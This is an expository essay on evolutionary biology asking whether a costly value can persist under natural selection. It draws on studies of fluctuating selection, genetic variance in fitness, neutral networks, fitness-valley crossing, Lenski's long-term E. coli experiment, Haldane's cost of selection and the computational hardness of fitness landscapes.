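A costly value could last much longer if selection against it stopped or reversed every few years. Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson (2009) seemed to find this pattern in *It's about time*, which compiled 5,519 estimates of selection from 89 studies that had measured the same population repeatedly. Selection often varied considerably in strength from year to year and frequently changed direction, though they warned that sampling error might exaggerate the variation.

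Sampling error can make selection look much more variable than it is. If the true gradient is 0.05 every year and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, two successive estimates will have opposite signs 43% of the time, as if selection had reversed direction. Morrissey and Hadfield (2012), in *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*, reanalysed the data with a model that separates real variation from sampling error. Error accounted for about 90% of the variation over time and for many, perhaps most, of the reversals.

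The 2012 review by Kingsolver and colleagues, including Siepielski and Carlson, largely accepted Morrissey and Hadfield's result but disputed the word "remarkably". Morrissey and Hadfield measured consistency by comparing variation over time with variation between traits. Variation between traits includes differences between species and sites, and even depends on arbitrary choices such as whether to record development time or development rate, so the index comes out high. But the review agreed that there is little support for frequent reversals in most populations.

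Kingsolver and Diamond had asked how much selection remains when it is added up over the years, which is more useful for judging whether a costly trait can survive. The estimated direction of selection changed from one period to the next about a quarter of the time, mostly where selection was weak. The changes cut cumulative selection by more than half in only 21% of cases.

Selection mostly keeps the same direction from year to year in some populations and reverses in others. *Speeding Up Microevolution*, a study of a wild bird population, found that 29 of 35 annual estimates favoured earlier laying. In *Spatially and temporally varying selection influence species boundaries in two sympatric Mimulus*, one analysis of meadow monkeyflowers found selection for tall, early-flowering plants in 2013 and for short, late-flowering ones in 2019, a wetter year. Caruso (2017) found that selection varied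 more among experimental treatments than among the years and places that observers compare, so larger changes in conditions may affect selection more than ordinary weather does.

### The puzzle of stasis

A selection gradient of 0.16 and a heritability of 0.3 should move a trait by nearly five standard deviations in 100 generations. Wild populations seldom change that fast. Only about 10% of measured rates exceed 0.03 standard deviations per generation, and many studies that test for a response to selection find none. Biologists call this mismatch the paradox of stasis.

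One of several explanations Kingsolver and Diamond tested is that components of fitness conflict, so that a trait which helps an animal breed also shortens its life. *Trade‐off between fecundity and survival generates stabilizing selection on gall size* reports such a conflict. Fecundity strongly favoured larger galls (the growths on plants in which some insects develop), with a selection gradient of 0.74, while survival favoured smaller ones. But across 304 pairs of estimates, selection through the two components acted in the same direction in 57% and cancelled almost exactly in only 2%.

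Another explanation is that selection on one trait also affects traits correlated with it. Selection for larger bodies may be offset by selection for faster development, which keeps bodies small. Kingsolver and Diamond found this effect for body size, where total selection was often much weaker than direct selection, but not for other traits. The reversals over time described above explained little.

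That left stabilising selection, in which animals near some optimum do best. If a population is close to its optimum, fitness should curve downwards on both sides of the average, but upward and downward curves were about equally common, again except for body size. This is a poor test, because studies of a hundred animals contain few extreme individuals and a fitted curve can bend the wrong way if the population is far from the peak.

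de Villemereuil, Charmantier and colleagues, in *Fluctuating optimum and temporally variable selection on breeding date*, avoided some of these problems by fitting a peak directly to individual records from 39 bird and mammal datasets, some of them 63 years long. Their model makes fitness fall away from the best date, θ, as

exp(−(z − θ)² / 2ω²),

where ω is the width of the peak. Models with a peak had more support than models in which earlier or later was always better, though not by much for birds. The best date moved from year to year, which changed the strength of selection but not its direction. Many animals also shifted their own breeding dates to follow it.

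The peaks were broad. For birds, ω averaged about 6.2 standard deviations, so breeding one standard deviation from the best date reduces the year's success by only 1.3%, and two standard deviations by 5%. But birds on average bred later than the best date, and the further a population is from its peak, the more each extra step reduces success.

### Genetic variance in fitness

Studying traits one at a time always leaves out most of them. A theorem by the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher avoids this problem. It states that selection raises average fitness each generation by a proportion equal to the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, which is roughly how much reproductive success varies because of inherited differences. This variance includes the effects of every trait that influences fitness, including traits nobody has measured.

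*Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) estimated this variance for 19 populations of birds and mammals, using family trees and lifetime numbers of offspring for 249,430 animals. The mean was 0.185, twice the earlier figure, and the median was 0.10, four times the earlier figure. The median implies that, other things being equal, selection was raising fitness by at least 10% per generation in half the populations. The statistical evidence for genetic variance in fitness was clear in about half of the 19 populations.

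Most of the variation in how many offspring animals had over their lifetimes still came from luck. Inherited differences explained only about 3% of it, and less than 1% in 11 populations. An animal with poor genes may well have more offspring than one with good genes, but across thousands of animals, genetic differences still determine the direction in which the population evolves.

Other populations show less genetic variance in fitness. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis found almost none in the lifetime fitness of common terns, though their estimate was highly uncertain (*The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, 2022). McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues found very little in red squirrels (*Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, 2014).

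The variance in fitness also limits how fast any trait can respond to selection. The limit, in standard deviations per generation, is the square root of the product of the trait's heritability and the variance in fitness. With a heritability of 0.3 and a variance of 0.185, the limit is 0.24. Observed changes are far slower. Selection may be spread over many traits that each change a little, and changes in the environment can hide genetic change. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* adds, based on simulations that used Kingsolver and Diamond's estimates, that populations may be unable to sustain fast change.

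None of the 19 populations grew as a steady 10% gain would imply. Bonnet and colleagues infer that harmful mutations, immigrants with less suitable genes and worsening surroundings offset the gain. If so, a stable population size is poor evidence of slack, because strong selection can be the only thing keeping the population from shrinking, and a lineage that stopped adapting would fall behind. How common this is remains uncertain. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* notes that the well-known cases of rapid adaptation mostly involve drastic changes such as poisoned soils, and much less is known about ordinary conditions.

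### Selection in ancient human DNA

Ancient DNA lets biologists measure selection over thousands of years, whereas field studies last decades at most. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over 18,000 years. They tested whether each of 9.7 million genetic variants had steadily become more or less common, by more than migration and shared ancestry could explain. They found 479 independent cases and estimate that there are thousands more.

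Among variants with detectable selection, the median selection coefficient was 0.86%, so the typical selected variant is probably under weaker selection. In the study's model, the log of a variant's odds changes by its selection coefficient every two generations, so a variant with a 0.86% disadvantage would take about 31,000 years to fall from 50% of the population to 1%. One variant linked to male baldness, with a similar disadvantage, fell from about 50% to 20% in 7,000 years.

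Directional selection nevertheless accounted for only about 2% of all changes in the frequency of variants. Migration, drift and other processes caused the rest. A wider survey by Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found 31 signals among 7,244 people from five world regions. The gap between 31 and 479 probably comes from differences in sample size and method, and neither count is final. Akbari and colleagues also checked 38 signals from earlier scans, and 20 did not reappear.

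The human data also show stasis. If selection this widespread had lasted for tens of thousands of years, human populations should differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at only a handful. Akbari and colleagues conclude that selection must have changed over time, and that it probably intensified after farming began. A variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%. This is compatible with Morrissey and Hadfield's findings because their data cover years rather than millennia. Selection can keep the same direction for decades and still reverse when diets or diseases change.

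### In what sense selection is weak

Fisher's theorem also helps with Hereford's problem of the fifty traits. If traits are genetically independent, each adds its heritability (h²) times the square of its standardised gradient to the genetic variance in fitness. Dividing the total variance by one trait's contribution gives the number of traits that could be under selection of a given strength. The table uses the median variance of 0.10 and a heritability of 0.3.

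| Standardised gradient on each trait | Change per generation, in standard deviations | Independent traits needed to account for all the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.048 | 13 |
| 0.06 | 0.018 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | about 3,300 |

The calculation is rough because the gradients and the variance come from different species. But it suggests that the published median of 0.16 describes about a dozen important traits, and that selection on most others is much weaker.

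Inherited differences in fitness are often large, and selection on them seldom reverses from one year to the next, so selection in nature is not generally weak. The data do fit the narrower claim that selection on a randomly chosen trait is weak and that traits change slowly over long periods. A costly value can therefore last for some time. But even at a selection gradient of 0.01, a trait's mean shifts by one standard deviation in about 330 generations, or about 8,000 years for humans, if selection stays in the same direction.

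Weak selection alone would let a value persist indefinitely only if the value reduced fitness by less than the drift threshold, and no existing study is precise enough to show whether any trait's effect is that small. The smallest effects that Akbari and colleagues detected are almost a hundred times the threshold for a population with an effective size (Ne) of 10,000. Selection with a strength between those two values is too weak to measure but can still remove a trait.

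## Flat regions of the fitness landscape

Selection cannot favor either of two designs with equal fitness, however large the population. A value could therefore last a long time if holding it did not affect how well its holder competes. Biologists study such cases with a fitness landscape, which maps possible designs to their fitness and places similar designs close together. Height represents fitness, so selection moves a population uphill and has no effect where the landscape is flat.

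A fitness landscape can be flat, or nearly flat, in three ways. Some designs are exactly equal in fitness, like two spellings of a gene that produce the same protein. Near the top of a smooth peak, a small departure from the best design barely changes fitness. And two distant peaks may be about equally high, with worse designs in between. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but a country cannot switch a few drivers at a time.

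### Exactly equal designs

The standard example of exact equality is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA built as a chain of four kinds of unit. Some units pair up, so the chain folds back on itself, and the pattern of pairs is called its secondary structure, or shape. Schuster and Fontana, in *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, treat the sequence of units as the design and the shape as the thing selection acts on. A chain of n units has 4^n possible sequences, but the number of shapes is at most about

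1.48 × n^(−3/2) × 1.85^n.

For n = 100 this gives about 10^60 sequences and only about 10^24 shapes, so the average shape has at least 10^36 sequences, though some have far more than others. The roughly one billion sequences of length 30 that use only two of the four units fold into 218,820 shapes, and 93% of the sequences fold into the most common tenth of the shapes.

The sequences that fold into a common shape form a neutral network, a connected set of designs with equal fitness, linked by single changes (or sometimes, in RNA, by double changes). A population can drift along the network until most of the units in its sequences have changed, keeping the same shape but passing close to others. From a random sequence of length 100, any given common shape can be reached in about 15 changes on average. Drift can therefore bring a population next to an improvement that was previously out of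 reach. *New structural variation in evolutionary searches of RNA neutral networks* questions how much this closeness matters for innovation, partly because it may be peculiar to RNA, but still considers the networks important.

Schuster and Fontana also point out that mutation eventually removes any particular sequence on a neutral network, while selection preserves the shape. A value that is one of many equally good ways to build a competitor is like one of these sequences, in that selection neither works against it nor protects it.

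### How populations spread over a plateau

Designs that perform equally well can still differ in how often their copies fail. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen modelled a population reproducing with occasional mutations on a neutral network. A sequence with many neutral neighbours leaves more working offspring because more of its mutations are harmless. A large population therefore gathers in the well-connected parts of the network. In the model, the population's average number of neutral neighbours approaches the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of sequences one change apart and a 0 for every other pair.

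One test used RNA chains of length 18, where each sequence has 54 possible single changes. In one network of 51,028 sequences with the same shape, an average of 12.0 of these changes were neutral, meaning they kept the shape. The theory predicted that populations would settle at an average of 15.7, and simulated populations did, which made them 31% more robust than if they had spread out at random. The full effect appeared only when population size times mutation rate exceeded about 500. When that product is well below 1, the whole population sits on one sequence at a time and wanders at random, without gaining extra robustness. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) adds that the degree of robustness depends on the layout of the whole network, so a simple attraction towards well-connected parts does not fully describe the process.

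Designs that work equally well can differ considerably in how well they withstand copying errors. If one copy in ten contains a mutation, 94.4% of the offspring of the best-connected sequence on this network stay on the network, compared with 90.2% for the worst-connected. A way of life that works as well as its rivals but collapses whenever someone passes on a detail wrongly would have a similar disadvantage.

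At high mutation rates, robustness can outweigh speed. Wilke and colleagues showed this in 2001 using Avida, software in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete for space. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes the design, in which the researchers evolved pairs of organisms from a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The organism adapted to the low rate had the higher fitness, but when the two competed, the less fit organism began to win as the mutation rate rose. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the winner sits on a lower but flatter fitness peak, where mutations do less damage. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that others later extended the work to phage, the viruses that infect bacteria. *Self-replicating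 artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar effect in self-copying neural networks, where lethal mutations became rarer over time.

A type's growth depends on its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that escape harmful mutations. Suppose one type copies itself 20% faster than its rival, but 80% of its mutations are harmful, compared with 40% of the rival's. With an average of U mutations per copy, the share of offspring that escape harm is e^(−0.8U) for the faster type and e^(−0.4U) for the slower one. The slower type wins once U exceeds ln(1.2)/0.4, or about 0.46.

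The slower type wins such a contest because robustness to mutation is part of fitness when copying is unreliable, not because it has slack. The mutation rate also has to be high for this to happen. In *E. coli*, mutations that affect fitness are so rare that even complete immunity to them wouldn't offset a 0.1% disadvantage in speed.

### Close to a peak

At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero, so the loss of fitness grows with the square of the distance from the top. In suitable units,

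fitness = 1 − d²,

where d is the departure from the best design. A departure of 0.1 costs 1%, and one of 0.01 costs 0.01%.

A shop that sets its own price is an everyday example. Suppose it has no costs and its sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. If its price differs from the most profitable one by a fraction d, its profit is (1 − d²) times the maximum. A generous owner can therefore charge 10% less than the most profitable price, sell 10% more and lose only 1% of the profit. Charging 1% less would lose only 0.01%. A competitor with a 0.01% disadvantage would take about 46,000 generations to fall from half the population to 1%.

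With an effective population size (Ne) of 10,000, drift outweighs selection only within 0.005 of the best design. If Ne is a hundred times larger, this range is a tenth as wide. Even the broad fitness peaks for birds' breeding dates are effectively flat only within about 0.04 standard deviations of the best date when Ne is 10,000.

Small departures also add up. A competitor off by 0.01 in one respect loses 0.01%, but one off by 0.01 in a hundred independent respects loses 1%. The loss from a small step is tiny only near the peak. Moving from 0.10 to 0.11 reduces fitness by another 0.21%, 21 times as much as the first step of 0.01. A competitor that has already departed from the best design for other reasons therefore loses much more by indulging a value.

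### Crossing a valley

*Studies On Slack* describes a landscape with separate peaks. Alexander imagines animals that need three parts to make a working eye. The parts can evolve only in order and by rare mutations, and each one makes an animal eat 1% more food. They are useless until an animal has all three, which make it far fitter than the rest. Animals with no parts are on a low peak, those with all three are on a high peak, and those with one or two are in the valley between. Alexander thinks animals are most likely to cross the valley under moderate competition, because an animal with one part can then survive by luck long enough to have a descendant with the second.

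Population genetics describes two ways to cross a fitness valley. In a small population, chance can spread the first part to everyone. According to *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019), this happens when population size times the loss of fitness is about 1, which means about 100 animals for a loss of 1%. In a large population the first part never spreads, but mutation keeps producing a few carriers, and one of them may gain the next part before its line dies out. Geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling, because most of the population never enters the valley. *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition* (2018) recounts the argument that the expected wait is shorter in larger populations because they produce more carriers.

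The table gives rough waiting times for a simpler eye with two parts. The first part alone lowers fitness by 1%, and both together raise it by 10%. The mutation rate is one in a million per gene copy, one copy of each part is enough, the two parts are inherited together, and no mutation removes the first part once everyone has it.

| Population size | Usual way across | Expected wait, in generations |
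|---|---|---|
| 25 | Chance spreads the first part to everyone | 2 million |
| 100 | Chance spreads the first part to everyone | 13 million |
| 1,000 | A rare carrier gains the second part | 28 million |
| 10,000 | A rare carrier gains the second part | 3 million |
| 1 million | A rare carrier gains the second part | 28,000 |

Reducing the population from 1,000 to 25 weakens selection and speeds up the crossing about fifteenfold. Reducing it from a million to 1,000 also weakens selection, but slows the crossing a thousandfold. With Alexander's three parts, the second useless part makes the wait in the population of a million about 20,000 times longer, to more than 500 million generations.

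Reducing the fitness disadvantage of the unfinished eye helps populations of every size evolve a complete one. If the first part reduced fitness by 0.1% instead of 1%, the population of a million would need about a tenth of the time. Alexander lists several ways in which evolutionary pressure could fall, including disasters that leave empty land to recolonise and dead whales that give a few lucky animals thousands of descendants. It matters which of these occurs, although he thinks it does not. While land is empty and food plentiful, having to eat 1% more may not reduce fitness. The whales only add luck, which lowers the effective population size (Ne). In a large population, that slows the crossing because bad luck eliminates more of the animals with a complete eye.

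*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) analyses a difficulty specific to large populations. While a few carriers are in the valley, their relatives may acquire simple improvements that raise fitness immediately. Each improvement that spreads raises the average fitness and puts the carriers at a greater disadvantage. Long detours are therefore less likely to succeed while simple improvements remain available.

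A valley can also protect a costly value. Suppose a firm's staff accept low pay because they believe in its mission. The firm might earn more by dropping the mission, but only if it changed its pay, hiring and management at the same time. Any one of these changes alone would leave it worse off, so the firm stays on its peak and keeps the mission. The protection fails if a rival starts out on the higher peak, because it has no valley to cross. Anything that makes valleys easier to cross, including the kind of slack Alexander recommends, also weakens the protection.

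### Which values cost nothing

Acting on most of the values in dispute uses up time, money or materials, and these values do not sit on a plateau. If a competitor spends a fraction c of its resources on something that brings no advantage, and grows in proportion to what is left, its fitness is 1 − c. The most competitive amount to spend is zero, and fitness falls in a straight line from there, so the loss is proportional to c rather than c². Spending 1% of resources on art lowers fitness by 1%, a hundred times the loss from setting a price 1% away from its best level. The exception is when extra resources bring no further advantage, as on the rats' island while food was plentiful.

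A value that only settles choices between equally good options may be neutral. If two kinds of stone are equally cheap, durable and popular with buyers, a builder can choose the more beautiful one and lose nothing. This holds only if the options are equal in all their effects and choosing between them takes no extra effort. Checking whether they are equal also uses resources. A value that slightly changes a choice with a smooth optimum, like the shopkeeper's generosity, does reduce fitness, but the reduction can be very small. Neither case covers a large expense such as building a cathedral.

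Even a perfectly neutral trait can disappear quickly, as happened in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, the longest-running evolution experiment on bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli*, six of which could use the sugar arabinose and six of which could not. The difference doesn't affect fitness in the experiment, and it turns colonies white or red on a test plate, so researchers use it as a marker. *LTEE Updates* (2025) reports that one of the white populations kept this neutral trait for 80,000 generations and then lost it in fewer than 800. About one colony in a hundred was red at 80,000 generations, about half were at 80,500, and all 54 were at 80,767. The mutation responsible had presumably arisen in a bacterium that also carried a useful mutation, and spread along with it.

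### Bacteria that keep improving

Lenski's experiment is also the main evidence against the idea that competitors reach a plateau and stay there. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with a limited supply of glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Researchers can also revive frozen samples, which lets evolved bacteria compete directly against their ancestors. The environment stays the same throughout, so fitness should have levelled off if the landscape had a peak within easy reach.

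In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Fitness here is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of the ancestor during a contest, and t is the number of generations. The first curve has a ceiling at about 1.70:

fitness = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4,431).

The second is a power law without a ceiling:

fitness = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950.

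Under the power law, improvement slows but never stops, and late in the experiment each doubling of elapsed time raises fitness by about 7%. The power law fitted the data better than the curve with a ceiling. When the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling underestimated it.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested both curves on new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. They ran more than 1,100 contests using samples from nine of the populations. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, average fitness rose by 5.1%, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the curve with a ceiling. All nine populations improved. A power law cannot hold forever in a physical world, but even extended over millions of generations,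 it predicts growth rates that some bacteria already achieve. The nine populations still differed slightly in fitness, partly because some had evolved higher mutation rates.

The trend has held up since. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. This changed the ranking of the twelve populations at almost every time point, but the long-term rise remained. Wiser (2015) found the same power law in Avida's digital organisms. In *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, yeast also kept improving at a declining rate. Lenski's experiment had reached 82,500 generations by November 2025.

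In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues disrupted most of the genes in the ancestral bacteria and in evolved strains, and measured how each disruption affected fitness. Most of the effects lay within 2% or 3% of zero. This is weak evidence for the plateau, because in a population with an Ne of a million, selection can act on differences tens of thousands of times smaller than 2%. Calling these mutations "nearly neutral" therefore mostly reflects the precision of the measurement. Clearly beneficial disruptions became rarer but did not run out, falling from 0.9% of the total in the ancestors to 0.5% after 50,000 generations.

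These beneficial disruptions usually destroy a gene's function, so bacteria often gain fitness by losing an ability. One early improvement was the deletion of a group of genes for using ribose, a sugar the flasks do not contain. The argument from competition predicts that a costly value would be lost in much the same way.

The power law does not reveal the shape of the landscape. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that a slowing rise in fitness fits several competing models, including some in which mutations do not interact. The landscape may also change. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* examined five mutations from the early generations that biologists had considered beneficial under all conditions, and found that their effects depended on how common they were. If so, a population can keep finding advantages partly because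 its own evolution changes which designs are best.

The evolved bacteria's higher fitness means that they are better at beating rivals in a shared flask, but *The stagnation paradox* points out that they produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. This resembles Alexander's trap, in which everyone competes harder and ends up with less, although the bacteria also changed in other ways, such as growing larger cells.

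The slowdown does not necessarily give late competitors more slack, even though they have less left to gain. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, the bacteria needed nearly 4,000 generations to improve by 1%, but a type whose growth rate was 1% lower than its rivals' would fall from half the population to 1% of it in about 660 generations, or a hundred days.

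## What it costs to find an optimum

Lenski's bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations in an unchanging environment, so a better design can be possible for a very long time before any competitor has it. One reason is that a competitor has to find it first. Another is that selection replaces a worse design only when its holders die early or leave fewer offspring, and a population can withstand only so many of these losses at once.

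### Haldane's selective deaths

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for one variant of a gene to replace another. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reconstructs his argument. If a share p of a population of N adults carries the better variant, and everyone else's chance of surviving is lower by a proportion s, then each generation has s(1 − p)N deaths that would not have happened had everyone carried the better variant. Haldane called these selective deaths, and the count can include offspring that less fertile parents never have.

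Selection raises p by about sp(1 − p) per generation, so each small increase in p takes N/p deaths per unit of increase. Adding these up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

total selective deaths = −N × ln(p₀).

The total number of deaths from selection does not depend on the selection coefficient s, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but for fewer generations. If the better variant starts at 1 in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population size. In species with two copies of each gene, the total is typically twice that, and Haldane settled on about 30 times the population size as a cautious estimate for nature.

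He then guessed that most species could sustain selective deaths of only about 10% of the population per generation. At that rate, the 30 populations' worth of deaths needed for one replacement would take 300 generations. Several replacements can overlap, but their deaths all count toward the same 10%. Selection can therefore work on only 20 harmful traits at once if each is held by half the population and lowers survival by 1%. Removing a slightly costly value would take as many deaths as removing a very costly one, and those deaths would fall under the same limit as the deaths needed to remove every other defect in the population.

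Haldane's limit soon seemed too strict, because proteins had changed faster than it allowed. Kimura's neutral theory could explain the faster rate, since changes that don't affect fitness need no selective deaths. But biologists now attribute many of the protein changes to selection, which again raises the question of how they could have happened so fast.

John Maynard Smith and John Sved replied in 1968 that one death can count towards many replacements. Under truncation selection, individuals survive if their overall quality is above some threshold. Suppose that 100 genes contribute equally to quality, that half the population has the better variant of each, and that the worst 10% of individuals die. The dead carry more than their share of bad variants at all 100 genes, so every better variant gains an advantage of nearly 4%. Truncation achieves this with one death for every nine survivors,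 while the same progress would take about 1.9 deaths per surviving adult if each gene caused its own separate deaths.

Truncation selection lowers the cost a great deal, but only if deaths depend on overall quality. A drought, for example, may kill the plants with shallow roots whatever their other merits. Matheson and colleagues add that Maynard Smith let half the population die each generation and assumed the survivors could always replace them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from truncation.

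Warren Ewens found a different mistake in 1970. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every better variant, but no such individual exists when many replacements are under way. In a population of a million, the fittest member is likely to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. If that individual is the standard and each variant gives a 1% advantage, Ewens's method allows a replacement about every 20 generations under the same 10% cap.

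Even so, the number of offspring parents can have limits how quickly selection can replace one gene variant with another. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each showed in 1971 that if k offspring per adult remain after deaths unrelated to selection, replacements must be at least −ln(p₀) / ln(k) generations apart on average, where p₀ is the new variant's starting share. The table uses a starting share of 1 in 10,000 and assumes each individual has one copy of each gene.

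| Offspring per adult (k) | Share that can die selectively | Minimum generations between replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 97 |
| 2 | 50% | 13 |
| 20 | 95% | 3 |

The answer therefore depends mostly on the 10% that Haldane guessed. Matheson and colleagues checked it against data from 517 strains of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, grown under eight combinations of place, water and crowding. Selective deaths made up 8.5% of all deaths in the mildest case and 95% in the harshest, a crowded, dry plot in Madrid. The conditions were artificial, and the 517 strains probably differ more than the members of one wild population do, but the experiment still makes it hard to treat 10% as a general ceiling. Matheson and colleagues also show that no general formula exists once selection acts at several stages of life, because a death at one stage can make room for survivors at another.

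Haldane's cost is real, but the figure of 300 generations can vary. The cost protects costly values most in species with few offspring to spare and many defects to remove.

### Climbs that take too long

Haldane assumed that the better variant already existed. A population that has to find its improvements one at a time can get stuck at a poor local optimum, where every small change lowers fitness, or it can keep improving without ever reaching an optimum.

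The second failure is surprising, because a design with n parts, each of which can be in state 0 or 1, is never more than n changes away from the best one. On a smooth landscape, where each part has a best state whatever the others are doing, a climb takes at most n steps. Long climbs become possible when the best state of one part depends on the others, so that a part may switch back and forth many times. Take three parts and suppose that fitness rises along the sequence

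000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

The climb takes seven steps, each of which changes one part and raises fitness. But the first design differs from the last in only one part, so changing that part at the start would have reached the peak in one step. With n parts, a climb of this kind can take 2^n − 1 steps.

A population that always moved to the fittest neighbouring design would avoid this detour. But in 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes where that rule also leads to a very long route, even though they have a single peak and a short path to it from every starting point. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) cites his example of a landscape with only 120 parts, where a population that made one improvement every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak.

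On other landscapes, no short path to a peak exists. Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) uses the NK model, in which each of n parts contributes to fitness according to its own state and the states of K others. Even with K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Kaznatcheev also proves, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, that no procedure can find a peak on all such landscapes in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by some fixed power of n). This includes procedures that use sexual reproduction or drift across valleys.

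These worst-case results show that hard landscapes exist, but not that a typical landscape is hard or that a typical starting point is bad. They also assume that the landscape doesn't change and that a design's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. Kaznatcheev accepts that real landscapes stay fixed only over short or moderate periods.

Many landscapes are easy to climb. According to *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Vazquez Alferez, 2024), no climb takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps if the n parts influence one another in pairs and the links between them form no loops. For 120 parts, the limit is 7,260 steps. In a broader class of landscapes, the parts can be ordered so that each one's best state depends only on earlier parts. Taking uphill steps at random finds the peak quickly in this class because the parts settle one after another, but always taking the steepest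 step can require exponentially many steps.

Nobody knows which kind is common in nature. Most of the complete landscapes biologists have measured cover only a handful of mutations. In one well-known case, five mutations together made a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic, and resistance rose at every step in 18 of the 120 possible orders of acquiring them. Biologists can infer almost nothing from such a small region about the length of climbs across a whole genome. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from Kaznatcheev's constructions, which they consider gross simplifications of evolution.

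The bacteria in Lenski's flasks have kept improving, but at a slowing rate, which the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes as consistent with Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes. This is weak support for his theory, since several other models fit the same curve. Lenski estimated that as few as 100 beneficial single-letter mutations had spread through a population in its first 20,000 generations, and 100 such steps could be the start of either a long path or an endless one.

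When an optimum is hard to find, every competitor falls short of it, but each is still vulnerable to rivals that get slightly closer. The difficulty of search also does little to protect values that simply use up resources. If spending on art lowers fitness whatever else a competitor does, any competitor that spends on art can improve in a single step by stopping. Difficult search protects a value only if dropping it has to be combined with other, undiscovered changes to improve fitness.

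### Deciding how long to decide

People and firms can look ahead before they act, but looking ahead also takes time. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon proposed that real agents satisfice, meaning they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it.

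Suppose a woman is selling her house. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and waiting for each one costs her $500. Her best policy is to accept the first offer above $290,000, which leaves her with an average of $290,000 after waiting costs. If she accepts the first offer above $280,000 instead, she averages $287,500, which is less than 1% lower. A competitor whose policy is no better than hers would not gain on her.

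She could calculate the best standard only because the example supplied the range of offers and the cost of waiting. A real seller would have to find these out and decide how much effort to spend doing so. That decision also takes effort, so she would have to decide how long to think about it, and so on without end. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues conclude in *The roots of rationality* that some inflexible core must stop the regress, and that even an agent that tries to allow for the effort its own thinking takes can only approximate the optimum.

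Simple rules of thumb don't clearly escape the problem. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, objects that an agent with several rules has to decide which to use, which can start another regress. Evolution might have chosen the rules in advance, but then it had to solve the problem. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three theories that say minds find decisions easy because they have suitable shortcuts. In all three, finding the right shortcuts is a problem that no procedure, including evolution, can reliably solve in a reasonable time.

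Every agent therefore follows some rules that it has not itself shown to be best. A habit that makes an agent less competitive can survive among these rules until a rival with a better rule appears.

### Moving targets

The best design can also change before selection has time to reach it. A variant with a 1% advantage that starts at 1% of a population reaches only 2.7% after 100 generations. If changing conditions then remove the advantage, it stops spreading, whereas a variant with a 10% advantage would already have taken over. Change therefore protects competitors mainly from rivals with small advantages.

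Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, applies this to institutions. He asks whether competition might push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks it did when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. Many practices that look like competitive handicaps are widespread today. His example, which he admits is controversial, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. One of his explanations is that technology changes too fast for selection to keep up. The institutions that suit one level of technology don't have time to spread everywhere before the next level favours others. They would have more time if technological change slowed or stopped, so he warns against treating the present as a guide to the long-run future.

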